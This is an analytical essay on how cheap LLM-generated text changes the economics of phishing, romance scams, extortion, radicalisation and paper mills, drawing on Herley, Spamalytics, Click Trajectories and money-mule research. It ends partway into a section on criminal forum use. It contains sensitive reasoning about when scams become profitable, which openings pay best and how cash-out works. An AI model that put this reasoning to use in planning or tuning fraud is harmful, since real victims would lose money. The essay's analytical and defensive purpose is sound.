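# Fraud, extortion, radicalisation and fake publications when each attempt costs almost nothing

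## How the cost of an attempt sets the success rate an attacker needs

In a mass fraud, a swindler contacts a very large number of people. Almost all of them ignore the message or see through it, and the few who pay cover the cost of contacting everyone else. Extortion by email works the same way, and so, with some differences, do online recruitment into violent movements and the trade in fabricated research papers. In all of them, the cost of an attempt determines how often the attacker needs to succeed. A swindler has to pick targets carefully and win fairly often if each attempt takes an hour of someone's work, but a tiny success rate is enough if it costs a fraction of a cent.

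Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed that price. They can write fluent text for cents or less, tailor it to facts about the recipient, and keep up a conversation. How much this helps an attacker depends on what an attempt used to cost and what the attacker still has to pay for once the writing is cheap. A short formula separates these costs.

### The break-even formula

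An *attempt* is one message, conversation or submission aimed at one target. The attacker pays two costs for each attempt, whether or not it works. The generation cost, g, is the cost of producing the content, including any conversation that follows the opening message. The sending cost, s, is the cost of reaching the target, which covers finding the address, opening accounts, delivering the message and replacing whatever the email or phone company blocks.

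Income comes only from the attempts that do work. L is the loss per victim, the amount one successful attempt takes. The attacker rarely keeps all of it, because banks stop some payments, victims claw some back and launderers charge fees, so w stands for the share the attacker keeps. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average attempt brings in p × w × L and costs g + s. The average profit is therefore

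p × w × L − (g + s)

and the attacker breaks even where that equals zero. Solving for p gives the break-even success rate:

p* = (g + s) / (w × L)

An attacker who succeeds more often than the break-even rate, p*, makes money. Halving the total cost halves p*, and so does doubling the amount the attacker keeps from each victim.

Suppose a successful email takes $1,000 from the victim, the attacker keeps every dollar (w = 1) and sending is free (s = 0). If a person paid $20 an hour takes 7.2 minutes to write each email, each one costs $2.40. The required success rate, p*, is then 2.40 / 1,000, or 0.0024, which is one success in about 417 attempts. If a program writes the email for three cents, p* is 80 times smaller, at 0.00003, or one success in about 33,000 attempts. The wage is an assumption, but the writing time and the three cents are close to what Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A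 Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, recorded for emails tailored to a single recipient.

Three cents per attempt is still thirty times too expensive for an attacker who succeeds once in a million attempts. If each victim yields $1,000, that attacker breaks even only when an attempt costs a tenth of a cent, including the cost of finding and reaching the target.

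The example's assumption about the cost of sending favours the attacker most. If s is one cent, the automated email costs four cents in all, and p* rises to 1 in 25,000. If the text were free, the cent for sending would remain, and p* would be 0.01 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Better language models can't lower p* further unless they also make sending cheaper or each victim worth more.

| Case (L = $1,000, w = 1) | g | s | Break-even success rate |
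|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, free sending | $2.40 | 0 | 1 in 417 |
| Written by a model, free sending | $0.03 | 0 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Written by a model, one cent to send | $0.03 | $0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Free text, one cent to send | 0 | $0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |

The attacker's gain per success matters as much as the cost of an attempt. If the three-cent email is free to send, but the victim loses only $100 and the attacker keeps half, the attacker collects $50 per success and needs one success in about 1,700 attempts. The required success rate is then most of the way back to that of the hand-written email.

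The formula leaves out fixed costs and luck, both of which push attackers toward volume. Software, servers and staff cost the same whether the attacker makes ten attempts or ten million, so a fixed cost F spread over N attempts adds F / N to the cost of each. An attacker who succeeds once in 33,000 attempts on average still has about a 37% chance of catching nobody in 33,000 attempts. Reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly 100,000 attempts, or $3,000 at three cents each. A very low p* is only useful to an attacker who can find that many people to contact.

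### Bulk spam as the baseline

People said "one in a million" about junk email long before language models could write it. The Register, for example, reported the view of Enrique Salem, chief executive of the anti-spam firm Brightmail, that phishing pays if one recipient in a million responds. Nobody had good data at the time, because attackers did not publish their accounts and researchers could not ethically send a few hundred million spam messages to measure the response rate.

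Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, got round this by infiltrating Storm, a botnet that was already sending spam. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's operators sent orders from their servers to relay machines, which passed them on to the "worker" machines that sent the mail. The researchers ran eight of the relays and replaced the link in the spam with a link to a harmless copy of the advertised site. Apart from the link, people got the spam they would have got anyway, and the researchers could count the visitors to the site and see what they did there.

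The main campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, the workers received 347,590,389 addresses to mail. The researchers estimated that mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of the messages, or 24%. After excluding automated visitors such as security scanners, the team counted 10,522 visits to the site. Twenty-eight visitors tried to buy something, and all but one chose a male-enhancement product. The attempted purchases averaged nearly $100.

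These 28 "sales" were only attempts to buy, because the copied site returned an error at the checkout and nobody paid. Some of the 28 might have backed out or had their card refused. The figure comes from one campaign, sent through one botnet in the spring of 2008, and Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other kinds of spam.

The experiment produced 28 sales from about 350 million emails, a success rate of 1 in 12 million per attempt. For the same experiment, the economists Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, counted only messages that got past the blocking, which gives a rate of about 1 in 3 million (quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam*, 2012). Among people who reached the site, the rate was 1 in 376. All three rates are correct, but 1 in 12 million is the one to compare with p* because the spammer also pays to send the blocked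 messages.

That rate was too low to make money if the spammer paid retail prices for delivery. Kanich and colleagues put the retail price at a little under $80 per million messages, commissions in pharmacy schemes of this kind at about 40–50%, and the average sale at $98. If w is one half, p* is about 1 in 600,000, some 20 times the campaign's actual rate. They also concluded that retail delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper for the campaign to make money.

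Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers' best guess was that the pill sellers also ran the botnet, so they paid no one for delivery and spent mostly on wages for two or three good programmers. As some evidence for this, the pharmacy campaign and the botnet's own recruitment campaign mailed nearly the same mix of addresses. If the researchers were right, the break-even price was around $4 per million messages, and only an attacker who did their own sending could get costs that low. Such an attacker could do reasonably well. The researchers estimated they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which implied total pharmacy sales of roughly $7,000 a day.

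The cost of writing hardly matters here. Storm's software filled a template from lists of words, which made every message slightly different, and the operators could spread the cost of one template over hundreds of millions of emails. The cost of writing generic text, g, was already practically zero in 2008, and a language model cannot make it much lower. A model might write a more convincing advertisement, but that raises the actual success rate p without changing p*, the rate the attacker needs.

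Writing to one person individually and keeping up a conversation for days had not become cheaper. A hand-written email needs one success in 417 to break even, about 30,000 times the rate Storm achieved. Ten hours of messaging at $20 an hour costs $200, so at $1,000 per victim, one conversation in five has to end in payment. If software could hold the same conversation for a dollar, one in a thousand would be enough. Any large change that language models bring to the economics of fraud should show up much more in tailored messages and long conversations than in bulk advertising.

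### Clicks, replies and payments

Studies of deceptive email mostly measure the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test email, because clicks are easy to count and nobody has to lose money. The click rate is a poor stand-in for p, which counts only people whose money the attacker gets.

The share of visitors who do what the attacker wants depends on what they are asked to do. In the pharmacy campaign, 1 visitor in 376 tried to buy. Storm also sent fake greeting cards to spread itself to new machines. Visitors can see no downside to opening a greeting card, and Kanich and colleagues found that about 1 visitor in 12 in that campaign downloaded and ran the file.

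For phishing itself, the best evidence linking visits to losses comes from *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Over a year, the researchers recorded 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages, again excluding automated traffic, and matched the visits to later activity in the visitors' real accounts. At least 7.42% of the visitors gave up their login details and then suffered a fraudulent transaction. The fraud came on average 5.19 days after the visit, which left the company some time to step in. The data predate language models and cover accounts at only one organisation, so the percentage is a rough guide at best. Still, it shows that a 10% click rate in a study does not mean that 10% of people would lose money.

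A reply costs the attacker something before it earns anything. Suppose an opening message costs a tenth of a cent, one person in a thousand answers, and each answer leads to two hours of typing at $20 an hour. The typing adds four cents to the average attempt, 40 times the cost of the message. If a success earns $1,000, the typing raises the break-even rate from 1 in a million messages to about 1 in 24,000, or 1 in 24 of the people who reply. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, counts even a stolen password as a failure if the attacker cannot move money irreversibly out of the account.

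### What counts as success for each kind of harm

| Harm | One attempt | Success | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: a deceptive message that gets someone to hand over login details or money | One message to one recipient | The attacker gets money out of the account, or the recipient sends it | The part of the money that the attacker keeps |
| Romance-baiting scam: weeks of friendly or romantic messages that lead to a fake investment | One conversation, from the first message on | The target pays into the investment | The deposits, less laundering fees |
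| Extortion: a threat to expose or harm someone unless they pay | One threat to one person | The person pays | The ransom |
| Radicalisation: drawing someone into supporting or committing political violence | One message or conversation with one person | The person joins, or acts | A supporter or an attack |
| Fake papers: fabricated research that someone presents as real | One manuscript sent to one journal | The journal publishes it | A fee, or a line on a CV |

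The formula fits phishing, romance scams and extortion without changes. It also fits spear phishing (sending a deceptive message written for one recipient) when the aim is money. If the attacker instead wants access to a company's network, L has to be the value of that access to the attacker, which outsiders can seldom quantify.

A paper mill, a business that produces research papers and sells authorship of them, is paid by the customer whose name goes on the paper, not by the journal and readers it deceives. For fake papers, L can therefore be the customer's fee, as long as the fee depends on publication. Rejection is also less final than it is for an email, because the mill can send the same manuscript to another journal. If each journal had a one in ten chance of accepting it, and the journals decided independently, ten submissions would get it published about 65% of the time. When an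 author fakes a paper to win a promotion, there is no fee to use as L.

The money formula does not apply to radicalisation. A recruiter does not need income from recruits to carry on, so there is no success rate below which the work has to stop. With a budget of B dollars, the recruiter can expect p × B / (g + s) recruits. A thousand dollars buys about 417 attempts at $2.40 each, or about 33,000 at three cents, so if the success rate stayed the same there would be 80 times as many recruits. The rate might well fall, since a cheap automated approach could persuade far fewer people than a committed human would. Even then, a single recruit can commit a killing, so the number of recruits is a poor measure of the damage.

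Even when money is the motive, the formula does not measure harm, because attackers who barely break even can still impose large costs on the people they contact. Rao and Reiley estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers alone almost $20 billion a year.

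## The case that cheap generation brings new victims within reach

Most people who would fall for a given scam never hear from the scammer, who can't tell them apart from everyone else and can't afford to try everyone. If language models make each attempt much cheaper, scammers should reach many more of these people. In 2012 Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, modelled how the cost of each attempt limits the number of victims scammers reach. He presented this as good news, since it explained how so many vulnerable people escape harm, but it also means that their protection shrinks as the cost falls.

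### The attacker's sorting problem

Herley imagines a population in which a fraction d, the victim density, are viable targets, meaning people an attacker would profit from attacking. The attacker makes a net profit of G from attacking a viable target and loses C, the cost of the attack, on anyone else. Herley calls these wasted attacks false positives.

An attacker who goes after everyone makes d × G − (1 − d) × C per person on average, which is positive when

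d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, each success has to bring in a net gain of at least 99 times the cost of an attack for the attacker to avoid a loss.

This is the break-even rate p* in different notation. C is the cost of an attempt, g + s. G is the attacker's takings minus that cost, so G + C equals w × L, and C / (G + C) equals p*. Attacking everyone is profitable when the proportion of viable targets exceeds p*.

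When viable targets are rarer than that, the attacker has to choose whom to attack. Herley supposes that the attacker scores each person on whatever is visible, such as where they live or work, and attacks everyone above some threshold. Viable targets tend to score higher than other people, but the scores overlap. A lower threshold therefore catches more viable targets but also wastes effort on more of the others.

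Plotting the share of viable targets attacked (tp) against the share of non-viable people attacked (fp), for every possible threshold, gives what statisticians call an ROC curve. It rises steeply at first, while the attacker is picking only the best prospects, and then flattens out. Moving a little further along it adds d × G × Δtp in profit from viable targets and (1 − d) × C × Δfp in wasted effort. The attacker should stop where the two are equal, which is where the slope of the curve is

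Δtp / Δfp = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

A high slope means a very picky attacker. Rarer victims push it up, and cheaper attempts bring it down in direct proportion.

### Herley's example with cheaper attempts

In one of Herley's examples, 1 person in 100 is viable and a success earns nine times what an attack costs. The attacker's scoring ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. Herley models the scores in each group as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two averages must be 1.81 apart to reach that 90%. The best slope is 11, which is the number of non-viable people per viable one (99) times the ratio of cost to gain (1/9).

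With these bell curves, the slope at a threshold x is exp(μx − μ²/2), where μ is the 1.81 gap. Setting that equal to the required slope S and solving for x gives

x = μ/2 + ln(S)/μ

For S = 11, the threshold is 0.91 + 1.32 = 2.23. Non-viable people have an average score of zero, and only 1.3% of them score above 2.23. Viable people have an average score of 1.81, which is 0.42 below the threshold, and 34% of them score above it. The other two-thirds would have paid, but the attacker never tries them.

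The table gives the results of lowering the cost of each attempt while everything else, including G, stays the same. The population is one million, of whom 10,000 are viable.

| Cost of an attempt | Best slope | Threshold | Share of viable targets attacked | Share of others attacked | Victims | Wasted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 11 | 2.23 | 34% | 1.3% | 3,400 | 13,000 |
| C / 10 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 80% | 17% | 8,000 | 167,000 |
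| C / 100 | 0.11 | −0.31 | 98% | 62% | 9,800 | 616,000 |

(Strictly, G rises a little when C falls, because the attacker keeps the savings. Allowing for that gives 82% and 18% in the middle row and 99% and 64% in the last one.)

In this example, a hundredfold cut in cost nearly triples the number of victims and multiplies the wasted attempts by almost 50. People would therefore mostly notice many more approaches to targets who were never going to pay. The number of victims can't grow much further, because the attacker was already finding a third of the potential victims before the cut.

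The jump is far bigger when victims are rare. With the same 90% classifier, if 1 person in 10,000 is viable and a success earns 20 times the cost of an attack, the attacker in Herley's model pursues only 0.6% of viable targets. If the cost falls a hundredfold, that share rises to 51%. In a country of 200 million people, victims would rise from about 120 to about 10,000. This argument is strongest for scams that were hardly worth running because too few victims could be found.

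Herley also argued that people are better protected when they fall for different scams. Suppose the viable targets in the first example are split among 20 scams, so that each scam works on only one-twentieth as many people. Each group is then much harder to find, and the share attacked drops from 34% to about 2%. If attempts cost a hundredth as much, the share would be about 68%, so variety would protect far fewer people.

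To score potential victims, an attacker has to learn who is viable, mostly by attacking people. Herley thought a really good classifier might need hundreds of known victims to learn from. He called this a Catch-22, because an attacker whose victims are rare needs the classifier to find them. If 1 in 10,000 people is viable, an attacker picking at random would need about three million attempts to find 300 victims. Those attempts would cost $60 million at $20 each, or $90,000 at three cents each.

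### Why implausible scam emails paid

The title of Herley's paper asks why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria. These scammers send emails promising a share of a hidden fortune to anyone who helps move it abroad, then ask for one advance payment after another. The story is so well known that it has become a joke. Yet in the online catalogue of scam emails that Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country, although the scammers could easily have lied about that too.

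Herley's answer is that the absurd story filters out people who are unlikely to pay. Sending the first email costs next to nothing, and the labour starts when somebody replies, so the "attack" in his model is the correspondence, and C is the cost of keeping it up. Somebody who asks questions for two weeks and then backs out is a false positive who has wasted the scammer's time. Nearly everyone deletes an absurd email, which leaves the scammer with a small group of unusually trusting people. Herley accepted that a more sensible email would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but he expected it to make less money.

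Suppose, for example, that a million people get an absurd email, 100 reply, and 10 of those pay $1,000 each. Suppose also that a plausible email to the same million gets 2,000 replies and 20 payments.

| Opening email | Replies | Payments | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at 3 cents per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 100 | 10 | $8,000 | $9,997 |
| Plausible | 2,000 | 20 | −$20,000 | $19,940 |

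The plausible email brings in $10,000 more than the absurd one but also leads to 1,900 more conversations, so the scammer does better to send it whenever a conversation costs less than about $5.26.

A model can already hold a short conversation for much less than that. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, ran 1,200 simulated marketplace scams for a total of $18.12, or 1.5 cents per conversation. Each was a brief exchange about a delivery fee, with models playing both the seller and the buyer, so the results don't measure how often people would pay. Weeks of friendly messages would cost more, but they would have to cost about 350 times as much as one of these conversations to reach $5.26.

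The sorting can then happen later. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) suggested that automating the first few rounds of a conversation could identify gullible respondents. A scammer might let software talk to all 2,000 people who replied and step in only for the few who seemed ready to send money.

Conversations with the wrong people still cost scammers money, though, because some of those people may be decoys. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between automated scammers and automated decoys, programs that pose as victims until the scammer names an account to send money to. That account often belongs to a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. Once a defender reports the account, the scammer has to replace it. If one conversation in 50 ended that way and a new account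 cost $500 (again, invented numbers), decoys would add $10 to the average cost of a conversation, which is enough to make the absurd email the better choice again. So an automated scammer still has some reason to be picky, and how much depends on how many decoys there are.

### What a small budget can buy

Herley considered the objection that if a success earns a thousand times the cost of an attack, an attacker could fail 999 times out of 1,000 and still recover the money spent. He replied that few attackers could afford so many failures. With 1,000 attacks at that success rate, the chance of catching nobody is again 37%, and at $20 per attack the attacker would have lost $20,000. An attacker who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success.

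After 500 failures, an attacker also can't tell whether the plan is sound but unlucky or whether there were never enough victims. Herley therefore expected attackers to require roughly one success in every 20 attacks, however large the gain from each success. With the 90% classifier and 1 viable person in 10,000, that requirement cuts the share of viable targets attacked from about 36% to 0.6%.

At three cents each, 1,000 failures cost $30. The attacker with $10,000 can make 333,000 attempts, and at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 there is practically no chance that they all fail. Testing a new scam also becomes cheap. If its true success rate is 1 in 1,000, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of a victim, and those now cost $90 instead of $60,000. At that price, an attacker can test many bad ideas. This may be the biggest change for small operators, since large criminal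 groups could always absorb the losses from a bad month.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, expressed the same constraint as a ratio. An attacker who needs one success in 20, when 1 person in 10,000 is viable, must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among viable people than among the rest. He doubted that many attackers could. But the three-cent email described earlier needs only 3 successes in 100,000. Viable people are more common than that, at 10 in 100,000, so the attacker can contact people at random. Herley described cost as the main limit on attackers. His examples of attacks that don't scale included spear phishing and the conversation stage of the Nigerian scam, both of which a model can now write.

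### Plausible openings, smaller targets and more languages

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Schneier, a security researcher, and Raghavan argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023) that scammers had always been limited by the labour of persuading the people who replied, not by a shortage of replies. They expected models to do this work, letting one person with a laptop run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, in any language. They also expected the opening stories to change from princes with fortunes to lonely strangers and promising investments. They thought a model's tendency to make things up confidently, a problem in most uses, would help with scams.

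They also claimed that many more people would fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than for the Nigerian prince. In Herley's terms, that means a higher d, the share of people who are viable victims. His equations show that cheaper attempts let an attacker reach more of the people who are already viable, but they don't show whether a better con makes more people viable, which is a question about persuasion. Manish Goregaokar predicted much the same in the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, warning that people who think they are too smart for the Nigerian scam should expect to face more sophisticated ones.

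Some evidence from before language models suggests that plausible openings reach more people. For *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?* (2015), Jakobsson and Yen showed 107 people a set of emails and asked them to name the main risk in each. The subjects did best on the two traditional Nigerian scams. On four targeted messages, such as replies to a classified ad, between 42% and 63% gave answers that the researchers classed as naive. Giving a naive answer in a survey is very different from sending money, but the gap between the two kinds of message is large. Jakobsson and Yen also believed that realistic scams were already replacing the absurd ones, so language models can't be the only cause of any such shift.

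The same caution applies to newer data. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which used Reddit posts to study scam texts, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that start by getting a reply. The largest types were romance approaches and fake wrong numbers. A text that seems meant for someone else is very different from the Nigerian prince opening, and the timing of the rise fits the arrival of ChatGPT, but it also fits other explanations. Squire cites a UN estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Forced labour also lowers the cost of a conversation, so by Herley's logic it should change the opening message in the same way, and a language model makes less difference where that has already happened.

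Smaller targets become viable when each attempt costs less. Somebody who could lose only $15 to a scammer isn't worth a $20 conversation but is well worth a three-cent one, so d itself grows as C falls. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to hacking in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They argued that attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and launching a generic attack on millions. They expected models to remove that choice and make it worthwhile to attack programs with only a few thousand users, or to tailor an attack to one ordinary person. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that didn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

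*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) made the same prediction for ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. The average payout had passed $2 million by 2025, and gangs preferred a few prominent victims to many small ones. The researchers' automated prototype cost about $0.70 in model time per run, which the researchers thought was low enough to make smaller victims worth extorting. That figure leaves out the cost of getting into the victim's network and collecting the ransom.

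Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024), in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, expected full automation to make a personalised phishing attack cost as little as a mass one, a saving of more than 95% with no loss of effectiveness. In Herley's first example, a 95% cut in C would raise the share of viable targets attacked from 34% to about 89%. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the claim about effectiveness, since automated emails in its experiment drew the same 54% click rate as those written by human experts.

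None of these sources tested the prediction about languages, but it fits Herley's point about variety. Speakers of a small language are a small pool of victims, and a scammer used to need someone who could write the language well to reach them. If a model can write it, adding a language costs almost nothing extra, and its speakers lose whatever protection their small numbers gave them.

### The missing data on success rates

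Herley never showed that absurd emails make more money. He counted what scammers send, and nobody outside the business knew what each kind of email earned. Umbres made this point in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* and offered other explanations for the pattern. Successful Nigerian scammers may have taught their relatives and friends, who copied what worked. A scammer in Nigeria can also supply local documents, phone numbers and accomplices far more easily than one pretending to be in Romania. Or inboxes may be full of emails from beginners who rarely catch anyone, while a few better scammers do well with stories that never mention Nigeria.

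The linguist Deborah Schaffer, who has studied the language of these emails, is also only partly persuaded. In Dark Reading's *Will Generative AI Kill the Nigerian Prince Scam?*, she says that many scammers are probably doing their best and don't write English very well.

These are good objections to Herley's explanation of why the emails looked the way they did, but they weaken the forecast less. If scammers sent bad emails because they couldn't write better ones, language models fix that, and plausible openings should spread even faster than Herley's theory implies. If scammers were copying each other, the old format could last for years, until enough of them saw someone do better with a new one.

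The lack of data also matters less as conversations get cheaper. At $20 each, a scammer needs to know fairly precisely how many of the extra 1,900 people who answer a plausible email will pay, because a wrong estimate can cost $38,000. At three cents each, all 1,900 conversations cost $57, and one more $1,000 victim covers that many times over. The forecast fails if practically none of the extra people who reply pay, or if the conversation was only a small part of the scammer's cost per victim. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Umbres's list of expenses includes international phone calls and the risk that somebody reports the scam.

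## The case that writing the message was never the main cost

Herley, whose model gives good reason to expect cheaper attempts to reach more victims, also supplied much of the case against that expectation. In several papers, he and his Microsoft colleague Florêncio argued that the hard part of fraud comes after someone falls for the message. The attacker has to turn a stolen password into money that nobody can take back, while competing with everyone else trying the same trick. If those are the main limits on fraud, software that writes better emails won't ease them much.

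### Getting money out of a stolen account

A thief who has somebody's bank password still has to move the money where the bank can't recover it, a step known as cash-out. Florêncio and Herley, in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), argued that this step limits the whole business. They started from an American rule, Regulation E, which caps a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer at $50 if the customer reports it within two days of discovering it. The cap holds even if the customer was careless. Banks cover the rest, so they have good reason to keep online transfers reversible. Most want the customer to come in or confirm by phone before an irreversible transfer.

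Thieves get round this with money mules, who often don't realise they are helping a criminal. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $100 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 as commission and wires $90 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $100 and takes it back from the mule. Nobody can reverse the wire, so the mule loses $90 to the thief. If the mule can't pay, the mule's bank absorbs the loss.

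Mules are hard to recruit and don't last long. The thief wants to move as much money as possible through each one before a victim raises the alarm, but large, quick transfers look suspicious to the bank and may tempt the mule to keep the money. Herley later wrote that a mule can be used once or twice before transactions start to bounce.

Suppose a gang can find 50 money mules a month, and each can forward $5,000. The gang can take $250,000 a month whether it holds 1,000 stolen passwords or 100,000. Better phishing emails would only bring it more passwords it can't use. In the break-even formula, an attempt succeeds only if it ends in money, so once the mules run out, sending twice as many emails halves the success rate. Florêncio and Herley made the same point about defence, arguing that a small drop in the number of stolen accounts would not reduce fraud.

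Their evidence for a shortage of mules was indirect, and they gave no count of mules. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, which handled $12 billion in payments that year. Fidelity, which managed $1.3 trillion, and three other giant investment firms together attracted less than 1% of attacks. Fidelity's login was no harder to get past, but PayPal made it much easier to send money to strangers. Stolen logins also sold for at most about 5% of the account balance, which suggests that buyers found it hard to empty the accounts. The two researchers had earlier explained the low prices differently, arguing that so many sellers cheated that buyers wouldn't pay much for anything. Both explanations could be true.

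The argument is also about account theft in which the thief pretends to be the customer. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) bases it on the customer always being able to disown a transfer made with a stolen password. In a romance-baiting scam, the customer willingly pays into the fake investment. A victim who believes in it will go to the branch, answer the bank's questions and sign the form. The mule shortage therefore limits password theft much more than it limits scams that work by persuasion, and language models save the most labour in long persuasive conversations.

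In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the same pair asked why so few of the attacks that are technically possible ever happen. Their answer was that large-scale attacks have to be profitable on average, and most aren't. For example, some bank accounts can be opened by anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than those few accounts are worth.

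As an invented example, suppose each name takes ten minutes to find at $20 an hour, and 1 name in 10,000 gives the attacker access to an account holding $1,000. A million names would cost $3.3 million and yield $100,000. If software could find each name for three cents, the cost would drop to $30,000 and the attack would make $70,000, provided the attacker could empty all 100 accounts. This argument is therefore much weaker than it was in 2011, because it depended on the cost of researching each person. Cheaper research doesn't weaken the mule argument, because it doesn't help attackers recruit mules.

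### The banks behind spam sales

Spammers who sell goods need a way to accept credit card payments. *Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, started from the observation that Viagra spam would make no economic sense if nobody bought the drug. *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, had already traced where the buyers' money went.

Between August and October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam, some from partners, including anti-spam companies, and some from spam-sending programs they ran in their own lab. They sent automated browsers to the advertised sites, covering the domains used in 98% of the links, and grouped the pages by similarity. Sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software accounted for 365 million links. These sites belonged to only 45 sales programs. Such a program typically runs the shop,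 arranges payment and delivery, and pays the spammer a commission of 30–50%.

The team then tried to place 120 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. The card network authorised 76 of the orders, and 56 were charged in full. Most of the goods arrived. The card records showed that only 13 banks had collected the payments. When the researchers weighted the programs by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods.

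The other services that spammers used were less concentrated and far easier to replace:

| What the spammer needs | Largest suppliers in 2010 | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar, almost 40% of domains | Under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | One Romanian provider, just over 10% of web servers | From about $30 a month |
| Bank account that accepts cards | Three banks, over 95% of goods | Set-up fees and at least five days' wait, often longer |

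Levchenko and colleagues assumed that all of a program's sites used the same bank, and their purchases mostly supported this. They proposed cutting off the payments but did not test the idea. They kept placing orders for four months and saw many programs change banks. Nearly all the moves were to banks already on the list of 13. Only one new bank appeared, but three of the large pharmacy programs moved to it around the same time.

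Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the Norwegian parent of a Latvian bank in the study had dropped a customer soon after the study came out. This probably did little damage by itself, because EvaPharmacy, one of the programs that had used the Latvian bank, had already started taking payments through a Russian one. Virus Bulletin also warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and that much spam doesn't sell anything directly.

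Later efforts to cut off payments led to a longer contest between investigators and payment processors. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how investigators place a test order with a counterfeit shop, trace the account that takes the payment and complain to Visa or Mastercard. The shops' payment processors responded by trying to detect and reject test orders, partly with shared blacklists. Any such filter makes mistakes, so it presumably turns away some real customers too.

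Better sales copy doesn't help a pill seller keep a bank account. But writing already cost less in bulk advertising than in the other trades, and a blackmailer or an investment scammer doesn't need to take card payments. The bank study is therefore good evidence of a bottleneck in bulk advertising, but much weaker evidence about the other trades.

### Competition for the same victims

Herley and Florêncio, in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), compared phishing to grazing on a pasture open to everyone, where each owner gains by adding another animal but overgrazing reduces the number the land can feed. Phishers share a pool of potential victims that recovers slowly, and new phishers keep joining until the average one earns no more than they would in another job. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* reported the researchers' conclusion that the average phisher made hundreds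 of dollars a year, not thousands. Herley told the site that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the returns: "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs".

Suppose that running a phishing campaign takes a year of work that would earn $20,000 elsewhere, and that phishing victims lose $1 million a year in total, however many campaigns there are. Fifty campaigns can break even, each taking $20,000. If a language model then cuts the work to about ten weeks, a campaign costs $4,000, and each of the fifty makes a $16,000 profit for a while. This attracts newcomers until there are 250 campaigns taking $4,000 each, and the average profit is zero again. People get five times as many phishing emails and lose the same amount of money.

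More campaigns could even reduce the total stolen. Suppose each campaign makes people a little warier, so the average take is $40,000 minus $400 for every campaign running. Fifty campaigns still take $20,000 each, or $1 million in total. At the lower cost, the number of campaigns settles at 90, each takes $4,000, and the total falls to $360,000.

| Case | Cost of a campaign | Campaigns | Total stolen | Average profit |
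|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | $20,000 | 50 | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| After, same pool of money | $4,000 | 250 | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| After, victims grow warier | $4,000 | 90 | $360,000 | 0 |
| After, pool doubles | $4,000 | 500 | $2,000,000 | 0 |

The last row shows what happens if cheap attempts also reach people who weren't worth attacking before, as Herley's targeting model implies. Attackers still make nothing on average, but victims lose twice as much. So the competition argument is a good reason to doubt that language models will make most fraudsters rich, but we can't infer much from it about victims' losses, which depend on whether the pool grows. A few skilled gangs could also do very well even if the average profit is zero.

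### What criminals on forums did with language models

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked at what criminals were doing with these tools. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. A search for words such as "GPT" and "Claude" found 97,895 threads started between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025. Software sorted these into topics. Two researchers read and classified 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the data to July 2026 and read another 575 threads. Most of the conclusions therefore rest on a few thousand threads that people read closely.

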